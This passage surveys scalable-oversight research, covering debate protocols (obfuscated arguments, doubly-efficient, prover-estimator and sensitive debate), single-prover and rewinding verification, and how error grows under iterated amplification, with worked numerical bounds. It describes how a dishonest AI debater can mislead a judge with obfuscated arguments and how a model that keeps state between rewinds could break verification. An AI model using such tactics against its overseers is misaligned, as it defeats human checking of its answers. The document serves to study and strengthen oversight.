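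Two assumptions give better results. One is that the features are independent pieces of evidence about a yes-or-no question, as when someone weighs the pros and cons of a car. Each argument then shifts the log-odds of the judge's belief p, ln(p/(1 − p)), by an amount that doesn't depend on the other arguments. Each debater presents their strongest evidence first. The final error in log-odds is the difference between the amounts of evidence the two sides left unsaid, so the judge can be right even if much is left unsaid, as long as the two amounts balance.

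This version also has an a posteriori bound. Suppose the answer depends on at most 50 features, each debater has revealed 20, and neither side's last argument moved the log-odds by more than 0.05. The ten remaining features can move the log-odds by at most 0.5 in total. If the judge ends at 80%, the correct probability is between about 71% and 87%. The calculation uses only the debate that took place and the limit of 50, but it assumes that the features are independent and that both debaters presented their best evidence first.

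The other assumption is that later features matter less and less. Suppose each argument reveals one more binary digit of a feature, and changing feature i by some amount changes the answer by at most L/2^i times that amount. Kovařík and Carey then bound the error by

L / 2^⌊√N⌋,

where ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N rounded down. With L = 1, the bound is about 0.001 after 100 rounds and about 0.000001 after 400. It falls long before anyone has revealed everything, but more and more slowly. Halving it takes 21 more rounds from round 100 and 41 more from round 400.

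To apply this bound, a developer would have to know L and how quickly the features lose importance. Kovařík and Carey also suggest checking whether the order of speaking matters, which requires neither. If swapping the order changes the judge's final estimate by δ, the worst error is at least δ/2. But a debate can pass this check and still fail badly, as on the "all ten" question, where the order makes no difference even when the error is 0.97.

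The model's main omission is claims about more than one feature. With such claims, Alice could state the XOR of each half of the list, Bob could challenge one half, and they could repeat this on the challenged half until the judge checked a single feature. For 1,024 features, this takes ten challenges instead of 1,024 rounds of revealing features. But the result then depends on Bob knowing which half's claim is false.

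### When neither debater can find the flaw

Barnes and Christiano found that a debater can exploit this dependence with an obfuscated argument, which is one that both debaters know is flawed, although neither can feasibly find the flaw.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly prove that it is composite without finding either prime. Suppose the dishonest debater argues that RSA-2048 is prime because

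- it has no prime factor below some number X, and
- it has no prime factor above X.

The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but she can only guess which. If she could reliably tell, she could repeat the process and factor the number, which nobody is known to have done. The dishonest debater can divide the range into thousands of intervals, at most two of which contain a factor, so nearly every interval the judge might check will support the lie.

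Perfect players could factor the number, so they would not have this problem. The 2018 theorem is still true, but it assumes an honest player who can do computations that real debaters cannot.

The trick works without cryptography. In Barnes and Christiano's example, a debater defending a false claim F picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, then argues "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, and nobody knows which. The debater then defends each of the two in the same way. After ten levels there are 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false, and an opponent who has to guess at each level has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it.

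Honest arguments can look much the same to the judge as flawed ones. In both cases, one debater says that a long argument is sound, and the other says that it contains an error but can't say where. In the RSA example, the honest debater might be able to convince the judge that factoring is much harder than testing for primes, so Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat debate. They were more worried about ordinary subjects, where the difference is harder to explain.

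The researchers had tested debate by having people debate physics problems. Judges had to pass a test of critical reasoning and get at least one easy physics question wrong, to ensure the problems were too hard for them. Several early tricks, such as evasiveness and ambiguous wording, had possible fixes, including cross-examination, but obfuscated arguments did not. As far as the researchers could tell, they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying.

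The honest arguments were also long. One already had around 30 claims when the researchers had expanded less than half of it. On the final claim the debaters disagreed about most, one gave a probability of roughly 100% and the other 96%, so judges often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

This is evidence that people can construct such arguments, but not of how often the arguments win. Barnes and Christiano reported no win rate. When a reader asked if they had tested whether other experts could find the flaws, the answer was "not systematically".

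They concluded that the hope behind the PSPACE and NEXP theorems was too optimistic. If debaters can do only polynomial work, the judge can trust only answers in the class MA, which are those with a polynomial-length proof that a randomised algorithm can check in polynomial time.

### Doubly-efficient debate

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that debate can reach this more modest target. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater must be able to win with polynomial work, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power, and the judge must do much less work than the honest debater.

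Consider a task that takes T steps, some of which ask the judge oracle a question of up to l bits. With cross-examination, the protocol is:

1. Alice writes out all T steps.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the entries it depends on, and checks it with at most one question to a human.

The honest debater does O(T log T) work, only slightly more than doing the task. The judge does O(l log T) work, and the number of human answers doesn't grow with T. If Alice must first propose a solution and then justify it, the same protocol applies to checking her solution.

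Obfuscation fails here because Bob can do every step himself. If Alice's answer is wrong, he can find an error by comparing her record with his own. If it's right, there is no error for a dishonest Bob to point to, however powerful he is. However, the protocol assumes that both debaters can predict human answers very accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate real models' abilities.

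### Uncertain judgements and a large constant

People often disagree, so a more realistic oracle answers yes with some probability. This randomness is a problem for the halving debate. Irving and colleagues noted that a dishonest debater could choose the random outcomes so that each step looked plausible but the final result was extremely unlikely.

In the 2023 protocol, Alice states a probability at each step. She and Bob then each supply a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part. The result decides the outcome, and it is fair as long as one of them is honest. If Bob thinks a stated probability is wrong, he stops the debate, and the judge asks many people that one question.

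The guarantee also requires the task to be K-Lipschitz: changing every oracle probability by at most ε must change the probability of a final yes by at most Kε. An average over a population satisfies this with a small K, but an XOR of everyone's answers doesn't. The honest side then wins with probability at least 60%, and O(K²) human answers are enough. Taking a majority over about 130 independent debates would raise this probability to 99%.

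The O(K²) bound on human answers doesn't depend on T, but its constant is very large. The published protocol sets d = 150K and has the judge collect 192d² log 100 human answers. With K = 1 and natural logarithms, that is about 20 million answers to one question. Having people check all T steps directly takes at most T answers, so by these figures debate needs fewer human answers only for tasks longer than about 20 million steps.

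A tighter proof might lower the number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem in the proof assistant Lean with different constants, and they recommend trusting those over the printed ones. But the printed protocol requires the judge to detect an error of 1/(4d) in a probability, or 1/600 when K = 1. A poll on an evenly divided question would need about 360,000 answers for twice its standard error to be that small.

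### The price of writing everything out

Doubly-efficient debate also requires an argument in which a human could judge every step, and T is the length of that argument. A model may reach the answer through much shorter reasoning, using patterns it learned from data and can't easily explain. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that the argument a human could judge might then be too long to produce, even if its length is only polynomial in the length of the model's reasoning.

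Suppose a model reasons in a million steps, and each would take a million human-readable steps to justify, so the full argument has a trillion steps. If Bob knows which step is wrong, Alice can write only her own million steps and expand the one he challenges, for a total of two million. But Bob may know that one of her steps is wrong without knowing which, as with the intervals for RSA-2048. He would then have to expand them all, and the debate would again take a trillion steps.

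One proposed remedy is for Bob to test Alice. In the RSA case, he can multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice which intervals contain a factor. If she confidently gives a wrong answer, he has shown that she claims knowledge she doesn't have. Bob needs test problems that look just like the real one but whose answers he knows. Making them is easy for factoring but infeasible for some puzzles built on cryptographic hash functions. Prover-estimator debate, a later protocol, deals with obfuscation differently.

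### Checking without an opponent

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) question whether developers can count on having two equally able debaters, one of whom is truthful. They try to do without the opponent.

Complexity theorists have long known that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true answer in PSPACE. But the proof needs a precise mathematical description of the whole computation, so it fails when some steps consult a black box such as human judgement. The debate theorem still holds when the computation includes such steps. If an answer depends on every one of a million human judgements being right, a verifier working alone has to check them all, whereas in a debate Bob looks for a wrong one so that the verifier doesn't have to check them all.

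Chen and colleagues therefore restrict themselves to robust computations, in which the answer stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the oracle's replies are wrong. To change the answer, a liar must falsify more than that fraction, so random checks will probably catch a false reply. With ε = 1%, 500 random checks would miss every false reply less than 1% of the time. The full protocols are more complicated because the prover might also lie about which questions the computation asked. In the most efficient version for robust computations, the number of human judgements still grows only in proportion to 1/ε.

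They suggest that developers could make some tasks robust to scattered mistakes in human judgement by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. An argument that fails if any one of its 1,024 steps is false isn't robust in this sense, and checking 500 steps at random would miss a single false step about half the time.

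## Debate between limited debaters: the bounds worked out in numbers

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments, but the debaters have to write out every step that a human could judge. Prover-estimator debate tries to avoid them without that requirement. The debaters still follow a single path through a tree of arguments, as in the halving debate, but Bob only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues revised the protocol's main theorem in July 2026, after Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who are now co-authors, found and fixed an error in it.

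### The rounds and the rewards

Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. An argument has d levels, and at each level a claim splits into q subclaims, so the full tree has q^d leaves, each small enough for a human to judge. An agreed rule, such as "all must be true" or "most must be true", determines whether a claim is true from the answers to its subclaims. A debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the original question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
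2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of answers to the subclaims. There are 2^q combinations.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities, combined with the rule, gives a verdict of 1 (true) or 0 (false) on the claim. If Alice said "too low", she earns the verdict minus Bob's earlier probability, multiplied by the stake for that round. If she said "too high", the sign is reversed, and if she said "about right", she earns nothing.
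5. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it until the debate reaches a leaf.
6. Alice makes a last bet on Bob's probability for the leaf, and a human's verdict replaces the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice earns. Suppose he gives a claim a 30% chance of being true, but his probabilities for its subclaims imply 80%. If Alice said that 30% was too low, she earns 0.5 times the stake on average. Bob therefore loses by contradicting himself in a direction that Alice predicted, and at the leaf he loses by contradicting the human. A copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate supplies the evidence for the leaf, so Alice can't tailor it to the dispute.

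### Why obfuscation stops paying

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. In an ordinary recursive debate, Bob would have to guess which one to challenge.

In prover-estimator debate, Bob can give a claim a probability of 0 and say that exactly one of its ten subclaims is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. These estimates are consistent because the claim is false whichever subclaim is false. Each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 otherwise, for an average of zero. Betting that it is too high also earns zero on average.

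Bob needs probabilities for whole combinations of subclaims because ten separate estimates of 90% would imply a 35% chance that all ten were true, which would contradict his earlier 0.

Alice could profit if she knew something about the flaw's location that Bob's probabilities didn't reflect. In the theorem, however, Bob's computation can call Alice's as a subroutine, so he can use whatever she knows. Bob can then make her average profit from the bets arbitrarily small if he uses enough computation.

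### Stability

The same tactic can hurt an honest prover. Suppose all ten subclaims are true, and Bob dishonestly gives the same probabilities as before. His estimate for the original claim is wrong by 1, but each subclaim estimate is wrong by only 0.1. After seven such levels, the error could be one in ten million, too small for Alice to earn much from exposing it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a useful reward only for arguments that aren't too sensitive to changes in their subclaims. An argument is ρ-stable if, at every split, changing the probability of each subclaim's true answer by at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε.

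The paper's example is the claim that most studies of a drug found it effective, when two-thirds of them did. If there are 600 studies, 400 support the drug, and about 100 of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. Reversing 100 of the 400 at random overturns the conclusion every time, but each supporting study has only a 1 in 4 chance of being reversed, so ρ is at least 4. It is also at most 4. If each supporting study is wrong with probability at most ε, the expected number of wrong ones is at most 400ε, so the chance of 100 or more being wrong is at most 400ε/100 = 4ε.

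The value of ρ depends heavily on the margin and the rule:

| True answers and rule | ρ |
|---|---|
| 9 of 9 true, majority needed | 9/5 = 1.8 |
| Two-thirds true, majority needed | 4 |
| 50 of 99 true, majority needed | 50 |
| q of q true, all needed | q |

The mistake in the earlier version came from its definition of stability, which limited changes in the conditional probability of one subclaim given the others. The corrected definition limits changes in each subclaim's overall probability.

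A mathematical proof usually falls in the last row of the table, because one false step can invalidate it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and leave empirical ones to debate. In code review, Alice would need enough tests that her case didn't depend on any single one. She needs only one stable argument, but if she has none, the protocol rejects her answer even if it is right. So instability makes the protocol less useful, but it doesn't help a dishonest prover.

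### What the theorems guarantee

The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, from 1/ρ^(d+1) for the initial reward to 1 for the final bet. The honest prover answers every subclaim correctly, bets in the direction of the truth, and always picks the subclaim on which Bob is furthest off. She then earns at least

1/ρ^(d+1)

on average, however much computing power Bob has.

To see why, let e₀ be the error in Bob's first probability and eᵢ the error in his probability for the subclaim that Alice picks at level i. Being wrong at the start gains him e₀/ρ^(d+1). At level i, stability limits his gain to

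(ρeᵢ − eᵢ₋₁)/ρ^(d+1−i),

and at the leaf he loses e_d. When these are added up, every error except the first cancels, leaving Bob with at most

e₀/ρ^(d+1) − e₀/ρ^d.

This is negative whenever ρ is above 1, so Bob does best by starting with the truth.

The figures in this running example come from substituting values into the formulas and don't appear in the paper. Suppose an argument has seven levels, each claim rests on a majority of nine subclaims, and all of them are true. Then ρ = 1.8, and the tree has about 4.8 million leaves. An honest Alice facing an honest Bob earns 1/1.8⁸, or about 0.0091. If Bob gives her true claim a probability of 0 and then avoids contradicting himself, the error he must hide shrinks by at most a factor of 1.8 per level, so at least 0.016 remains at the leaf, where Alice earns all of it.

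The second guarantee, soundness, covers a dishonest Alice. For every strategy she might use and every η above 0, there is an estimator that keeps her average payoff to at most

(fraction of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η.

Here n is the length of the question in bits, and the estimator is a circuit of size

O(q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η²),

in which each gate may run Alice's strategy once. This guarantee is an average over questions, so Bob may still lose to a false answer on a particular one.

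The proof constructs Bob by first giving all 2^q combinations equal probability. Whenever a test based on Alice's strategy can distinguish his probabilities from the truth by more than a tolerance δ, the construction adjusts them slightly. It stops after at most 9 × 2^q/δ² adjustments, which is up to 3 × 10¹³ in the running example with η = 0.00018. Each adjustment requires knowing the true answers, which would take exponential computation, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody can run this procedure. The theorem proves that a good enough Bob exists but gives no practical way to find him.

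The last theorem turns both guarantees into a statement about accuracy. It concerns approximate equilibria in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then responds. Choose an error tolerance ε, which is separate from the ε in the definition of stability, and set

η = ε/ρ^(d+1).

Suppose neither player could gain η or more by switching strategy. Suppose also that Alice could know the answers to all the subclaims on all but a fraction η of questions, and that the argument is stable on all but another fraction η. Then Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε. The 5ε is made up of 2ε for questions without a suitable argument, ε for Bob's imperfect probabilities, and 2ε for the players' distance from equilibrium.

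In the running example, ε = 0.02 guarantees more than 90% accuracy, but η is only about 0.00018. So a suitable argument can be missing on at most about 1 question in 5,500 for each of the two reasons. Each player must also be within 0.00018 of their best possible payoff, in a game whose final stake is 1. The theorem doesn't cover whether training gets that close. With 20 levels instead of seven, these limits shrink to about 1 in 11 million.

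Alice's average payoff also provides an a posteriori check, because it limits how often she can be wrong. Suppose she earns 0.0088 in the running example. If Bob is within 0.00018 of his best response, and the theorem's estimator is available to him, she is right on at least 93% of questions. But the payoff alone can't establish that Bob is good enough, since a dishonest Alice could earn as much against a weak Bob. Measuring such a small payoff could also require many debates. If individual payoffs had a standard deviation of 0.1, reducing the standard error to 0.0001 would take a million debates.

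### When the bound beats searching the whole tree

Brown-Cohen and colleagues bound the total number of calls to the prover's strategies in one debate by O(q × 2^(3q) × n × d³/η²). They expect this to take less computation than expanding the whole tree of q^d leaves when ρ is much smaller than q. The rest of the formula determines how large an argument must be before debate takes less computation.

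With the value of η from the accuracy theorem, and ignoring n and the constant hidden by the O-notation, the bound is

q × 2^(3q) × d³ × ρ^(2d+2)/ε².

Again the figures are substitutions into the formula, with q = 9, ρ = 1.8 and ε = 0.02.

| Levels | Leaves in the full tree | Bound on the debate's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.8 × 10⁶ | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| 20 | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 40 | 1.5 × 10³⁸ | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
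| 41 | 1.3 × 10³⁹ | 5.8 × 10³⁸ |
| 50 | 5.2 × 10⁴⁷ | 4.1 × 10⁴³ |

The bound first drops below the number of leaves at 41 levels, when the tree has about 10³⁹ of them. A computer checking a billion billion leaves a second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. Including n would move the crossover to an even larger tree.

Dividing the bound by the number of leaves shows what determines the crossover:

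(q × 2^(3q) × ρ²/ε²) × d³ × (ρ²/q)^d.

The last factor shrinks with depth only if ρ² is below q. If ρ² is at least q, the ratio keeps growing, and the bound never falls permanently below the size of the tree. The halving debate has ρ = q = 2 when its conclusion is true, so ρ² exceeds q. The drug-trials argument has ρ = 4, so it needs more than 16 subclaims per level for the last factor to shrink, which makes 2^(3q) at least 2 × 10¹⁵. In the example, ρ²/q is 0.36, so the last factor falls quickly, but the first factor is about 10¹³.

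Changing the number of subclaims, q, barely helps. With unanimous answers under majority rule, ρ is 2q/(q + 1), and the crossover comes at about 10³⁸ leaves for q = 7, at 7 × 10³⁹ for q = 5 and at 4 × 10⁴⁹ for q = 3. Removing the factor 2^(3q) would help much more. For q = 9, it would move the crossover to 20 levels, or about 10¹⁹ leaves.

For arguments of realistic size, the theorem doesn't guarantee that prover-estimator debate takes less computation than checking everything. This doesn't show that debate needs a lot of computation or that it fails on small arguments, because the bound is an upper limit on the computation used by one particular Bob, whom the proof constructs for the worst possible Alice. A trained model might give good enough probabilities in a single pass. Smale's test for Newton's method is similarly conservative, since it rejects many starting points from which the method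 converges.

### A cheaper protocol for the same arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a protocol with a much smaller bound for the same class of stable arguments. It returns to a debate in which Alice states an answer to every subclaim. Bob can then either show that her argument is too sensitive, which makes her lose, or pick a subclaim to debate further. He picks the subclaim at random, so he doesn't have to know where the flaw is.

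Suppose Alice claims that a majority of nine subclaims are true, and also that each of the nine is true. If the majority claim is false, at least five subclaims are false, so Bob finds a false one with probability at least 5/9, which is 1/ρ, by picking a subclaim at random. For other rules, Bob may have to pick some subclaims with higher probability than others. He gets the right probabilities by solving a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

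The program assigns weights to sets of subclaims whose reversal would change the conclusion. It maximizes the total weight, with the constraint that the sets containing any one subclaim have a combined weight of at most 1. With nine unanimous answers there are 126 sets of five, and each subclaim belongs to 70 of them. Giving every set a weight of 1/70 achieves the maximum total, 126/70 = 1.8. Complexity theorists call this maximum the fractional block sensitivity, and it equals the smallest ρ for which the split is ρ-stable. The program's dual gives Bob's probabilities.

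After d levels, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. Li and colleagues repeat the debate O(ρ^d × log n) times to make a miss very unlikely. In the seven-level example, the chance in each run is at least 1 in 61, so about 280 runs catch a lie 99% of the time. Each run needs one human judgement. Alice states 63 subclaims per run, or about 18,000 in all, while the full tree has 4.8 million leaves. With three or more levels, Alice states fewer subclaims than the full tree has leaves.

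The protocol also has stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate, since it works for each individual question and not only on average. Honesty is a dominant strategy, so each debater can do well by following the honest procedure whatever the other does. Bob doesn't have to adapt his random choices to Alice's strategy, whereas the estimator has to adapt its probabilities.

Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box needs at least about ρ^d queries to find a flaw with constant probability. At 20 levels with ρ = 1.8, ρ^d is about 127,000. Better protocols can improve the constant, but reducing the number of queries much further would require some assumption about how human judgements relate to one another. The result doesn't settle how many resources prover-estimator debate itself needs, because the bound for that protocol might still be far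 too pessimistic.

### One prover and no opponent

Chen and colleagues handle limited debaters differently, using only one debater for robust computations, which tolerate a small fraction of wrong oracle answers.

The seven-level example is robust in this sense. To overturn the original conclusion, a liar has to falsify at least five of nine branches at every level, or 5⁷ = 78,125 of the 4.8 million leaves (about 1.6%). One random check therefore has about a 1 in 61 chance of finding a false leaf, the same as one run of Li and colleagues' debate. The two approaches need a similar number of human judgements here, but Alice expands one path per run of the debate, while a lone prover has to carry out the entire computation and then convince the verifier that the millions of recorded answers lead to the claimed output.

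That second task accounts for much of the computation. Consider a computation that makes a million oracle queries, has a circuit depth of 100 and tolerates errors in 1% of the answers. When no query depends on an earlier answer, Chen and colleagues' basic protocol needs on the order of a hundred oracle queries. But the verifier's own running time is on the order of 1% × 1,000,000 × 100, or a million operations, before logarithmic factors. If the queries come in several stages that depend on earlier answers, both the number of oracle queries and the verifier's running time grow with the number of stages.

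A cryptographic version reduces the verifier's work. The prover commits to all the queries and answers with a hash tree, which makes later changes detectable. It then proves that the committed answers lead to the claimed output, and the verifier opens random entries to compare with the oracle. With 1% robustness, the published protocol opens 200 entries. All 200 would miss the errors about 13% of the time, so a careful user would repeat the protocol. It is secure only against provers with limited computing power, because an unlimited one could break the hash function.

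Some such assumption is unavoidable. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover protocol can efficiently check every computation that uses an oracle. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proposes replacing both the honest opponent and robustness with signed answers. For example, a laboratory could digitally sign each test result, and the prover could then show that its computation used genuine results. This requires trusting the laboratory to sign only real results and to protect its signing key. It would save less work when the oracle is a person, who would have to answer every question in the computation because a model can predict their answers but can't forge their signature.

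### Rewinding and a measured crossover

In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) further reduce the resources needed by using the developer's control over the machine that runs the prover. The verifier can save the prover's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask a different question. The second answer can't depend on the first question, because the restored state predates that question.

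The prover runs the computation and keeps an encoded record of it, including every oracle answer. The verifier reads a few positions in the record to check that the recorded answers lead to the claimed output. Before each question, it rewinds the prover to the moment the prover fixed the record. Finally, the verifier compares a random sample of the recorded answers with the oracle's own. Rewinding replaces the hash tree, so the guarantee holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

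The number of oracle queries depends on the robustness of the computation and the acceptable risk of error, and doesn't have to grow with the length of the computation. The prover's work grows in proportion to that length, while the verifier's grows only slightly faster than the length of the input and output. The verifier's total excludes a preprocessing step in which it reads the whole circuit once, and the result can be reused for other inputs.

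Guan and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small classifier that received only six bright pixels of an image at a time and was about 59% accurate. Each computation queried the judge on many random sets of six pixels and took a majority vote on whether the image showed a particular digit. The number of queries, each an oracle gate in the circuit, ranged from 256 to about 67 million. The researchers set the chance of accepting a false result below about one in a trillion.

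| Judge questions in the computation | Judge queries by the verifier | Verifier's time relative to direct evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 times |
| About 1 million | 76 | 3.97 times |
| About 4.2 million | 76 | 1.17 times |
| About 17 million | 78 | 0.39 times |
| About 67 million | 80 | 0.12 times |

The crossover came at about seven million oracle gates. This figure was measured on running code, unlike the 10³⁹ leaves in the earlier calculation. The prover was slower than direct evaluation at every size, and on the largest computations it took about 60 times as long.

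The crossover would come much earlier with a slower judge. Guan and colleagues computed the classifier's answers in advance, so looking one up took less than a billionth of a second. If each answer instead took a person one minute, the protocol would be the better choice even for the smallest computation, requiring 76 minutes of judging instead of more than four hours.

The query count stayed near 76 because these votes were robust. Typically, about 31% of the judge's answers would have had to change to alter a result. If changing 1% were enough, the same formula would give about 2,800 queries. The researchers chose their 50 images partly for robustness, so the test doesn't measure how common it is. This task also didn't really need a prover, because the verifier could have estimated the majority by asking the judge about a similar number of random pixel sets. The protocol is meant for computations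 that process the answers further or use them to choose later questions.

Rewinding works only if restoring the model erases everything it learned after the saved point. A model that could write to a file or message another system might keep information about earlier questions, and the guarantee would no longer hold. The saved state must also include any random numbers the model uses. Guan and colleagues treat saving and restoring as requiring no work, but each restore of a large model means copying its state, and the protocol restores the prover before every question about the record.

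## Iterated amplification: how error moves through repeated rounds

In iterated amplification, each version of the model learns from answers that its predecessor helped produce. An error can therefore shrink or grow as it passes from one version to the next, and more rounds of training don't necessarily help.

### The algorithm and its first tests

Christiano and colleagues draw questions from a distribution D. A person, H, answers some of them with help from the model X, and a second model, H′, learns to imitate H. X trains on the answers that H′ and X produce together. These steps all happen at once, so training has no separate cycles, and X's target changes as X improves. To stabilize the target, the researchers have H′ use a running average of X over roughly the last 1,000 training batches instead of the newest version.

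They tried the method on five puzzles:

- following a shuffle of 64 items through up to 63 repetitions
- evaluating one variable in a list of 64 assignments
- adding up a function over all inputs that match a pattern
- finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points
- finding the label of the tree that contains a given point.

A hand-written program served as H. To find where an item ends up after 63 shuffles, the program queried X for the item's position after 31, queried X again for where an item starting from that position ends up after another 31, and looked up the last shuffle itself.

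X learned all five tasks. It used about twice as much computation per question as a model trained directly on correct answers, and learned at worst modestly more slowly. The directly trained model needed tens of millions of correct answers. Amplification needed no correct answers to the hard questions, only between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program that split them up. If people had to supply the data, they would have to supply far less of it with amplification. But these puzzles split up neatly, and the experiments don't show whether people can split up real tasks. In OpenAI's announcement, Christiano and Amodei described the work as exploration "in a preliminary way".

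The paper also reports accuracy on the shuffling task by the number of levels of subquestions a question needs. X was always less accurate than the amplified system it was copying. The amplified system was slightly less accurate at each level than X was at the level below, because it needed several correct replies from X.

To see how these errors accumulate, suppose X miscopies 1% of answers at every level, independently. A question about two or three shuffles can be answered without X's help, so the only error comes from copying, and X gets it right 99% of the time. At each further level, the answer depends on two replies from the level below, and one wrong reply makes it wrong unless another error cancels it.

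| Number of shuffles | Chance that X is right |
|---|---|
| 2–3 | 99% |
| 4–7 | 97% |
| 8–15 | 93% |
| 16–31 | 86% |
| 32–63 | 73% |

The training questions are spread evenly over these five groups, so the average error is about 10%, ten times the copying error.

### What the case for HCH rests on

No convergence theorem supports iterated amplification in the way that the theorems above support debate. Christiano and colleagues offer experiments and informal arguments.

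Correctness is easy to prove in one special case. Suppose every question breaks down, after at most d levels, into questions that H can answer alone, and X copies the amplified system perfectly. After one cycle X answers the bottom-level questions correctly, after two cycles it also answers those one level up, and after d cycles it answers every question correctly. The proof requires perfect copying at every step, and it doesn't apply to HCH, where the chain of consultations never ends.

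The argument that HCH is the limit of iterated amplification relies on HCH being the fixed point of amplification. It requires an infinite training distribution, which Hubinger calls impossible in practice. Even with unlimited resources, having a fixed point wouldn't prove that training moves towards it. For example, 0 is a fixed point of doubling, but repeatedly doubling any other number moves it further from 0.

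### A simple model of the error

The following model is an illustration and doesn't come from the literature on amplification. Let e(k) be the fraction of questions on which X, after k cycles, differs from the ideal answer. Let δ be the imitation error, the fraction of answers that X miscopies in one cycle. Let λ be the sensitivity of the amplified system to its helpers' errors, so that helpers who err at rate e produce final answers that err at a rate of at most λe. Then

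e(k+1) ≤ λe(k) + δ.

Applying this twice gives e(2) ≤ λ²e(0) + δ(1 + λ). After k cycles the bracket contains 1 + λ + … + λ^(k−1), which is a geometric series, so for any λ other than 1

e(k) ≤ λ^k × e(0) + δ × (1 − λ^k)/(1 − λ).

If λ is below 1, the influence of the starting model fades and the bound settles at an error floor of δ/(1 − λ). With λ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, the floor is 0.1. If the starting model is always wrong, the bound is 0.21 after 20 cycles and 0.105 after 50. Further cycles barely reduce the bound. Only more accurate copying or a less sensitive way of combining answers would lower the floor.

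If λ is above 1, the bound grows without limit, even from a perfect start. Here are both cases with δ = 0.01 and no initial error:

| Cycles | Bound with λ = 0.9 | Bound with λ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.088 | 0.57 |
| 25 | 0.093 | 0.98 |

After three cycles the two cases look nearly the same, so a developer who checked progress then would have trouble telling a process that levels off from one that might be heading for failure.

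These are upper bounds, so a λ above 1 doesn't prove that training will fail. In the shuffling task, each answer depends on two replies, which suggests a λ of about 2. But there are only five levels, and the bottom one doesn't use X, so after five cycles the starting model has no influence left and the error stops growing. Relying on a single λ can be misleading here, just as relying on eigenvalues was for transient growth.

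The value of λ also depends on whether errors occur together. Suppose H takes the majority of nine replies, all of which should be yes, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.09% of the time. In the worst case, exactly five replies are wrong whenever any are, and the majority is wrong 18% of the time. This gives a λ of 1.8, the same as ρ for this argument in prover-estimator debate.

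### When amplification asks new questions

A developer can estimate δ without knowing any correct answers, by comparing X's answers with the amplified system's. Christiano and colleagues made a similar comparison, enlarging the puzzles each time X reproduced at least 85% of the answers in its training data. But a small δ on the training questions doesn't keep λ small, because amplification can change which questions X has to answer.

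Suppose X helps compare transit designs, and 1% of its training questions are about interest rates. X gets all of those wrong and everything else right, so its average error is 1%. Later, H learns to delegate financial forecasts, and half of the subquestions are now about interest rates, so half of X's replies are wrong even though X hasn't changed.

In general, if no question comes up more than w times as often in amplification as in training, the error rate among amplification's subquestions is at most w times the average training error. In this example w is 50. The average error does not limit w, so a developer has to control w separately.

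Christiano and colleagues therefore require D to cover every subquestion that amplification will ask, as well as the questions people care about. They could arrange this for their puzzles. In the shuffling task, all the subquestions are spread evenly across four of the five groups in the training data, so w is only 1.25. For realistic tasks, they leave it to the system's designer to construct D.

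In an online discussion of the proposal, Christiano suggested that a developer could keep collecting the questions the system receives and train on those. Online learning theory can then guarantee a limit on the total number of excess mistakes over a long sequence, even if the questions change. A commenter pointed out that if the total so far is 1,000 below the limit, the next 1,000 answers could all be wrong without violating it. Christiano agreed, but replied that one could run the task 1,001 times, which would still be a tiny fraction of training. That works for a test that can be repeated, but he acknowledged that a deployed system could perform arbitrarily badly until it received corrective data, which would generally come too late if the failure were catastrophic.

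### Voting to reduce error

If an answer needs ten correct replies and each reply is wrong 1% of the time, the answer is wrong almost 10% of the time. In 2016, Christiano proposed offsetting this growth in error with a step called reliability amplification. Three copies of the agent discuss a decision, each proposes an action, and they vote on which proposals they approve of.

The simplest version is a majority vote on a yes-or-no question. If each copy is wrong with probability p, independently, then exactly two are wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p) and all three with probability p³. The majority is therefore wrong with probability

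3p² − 2p³.

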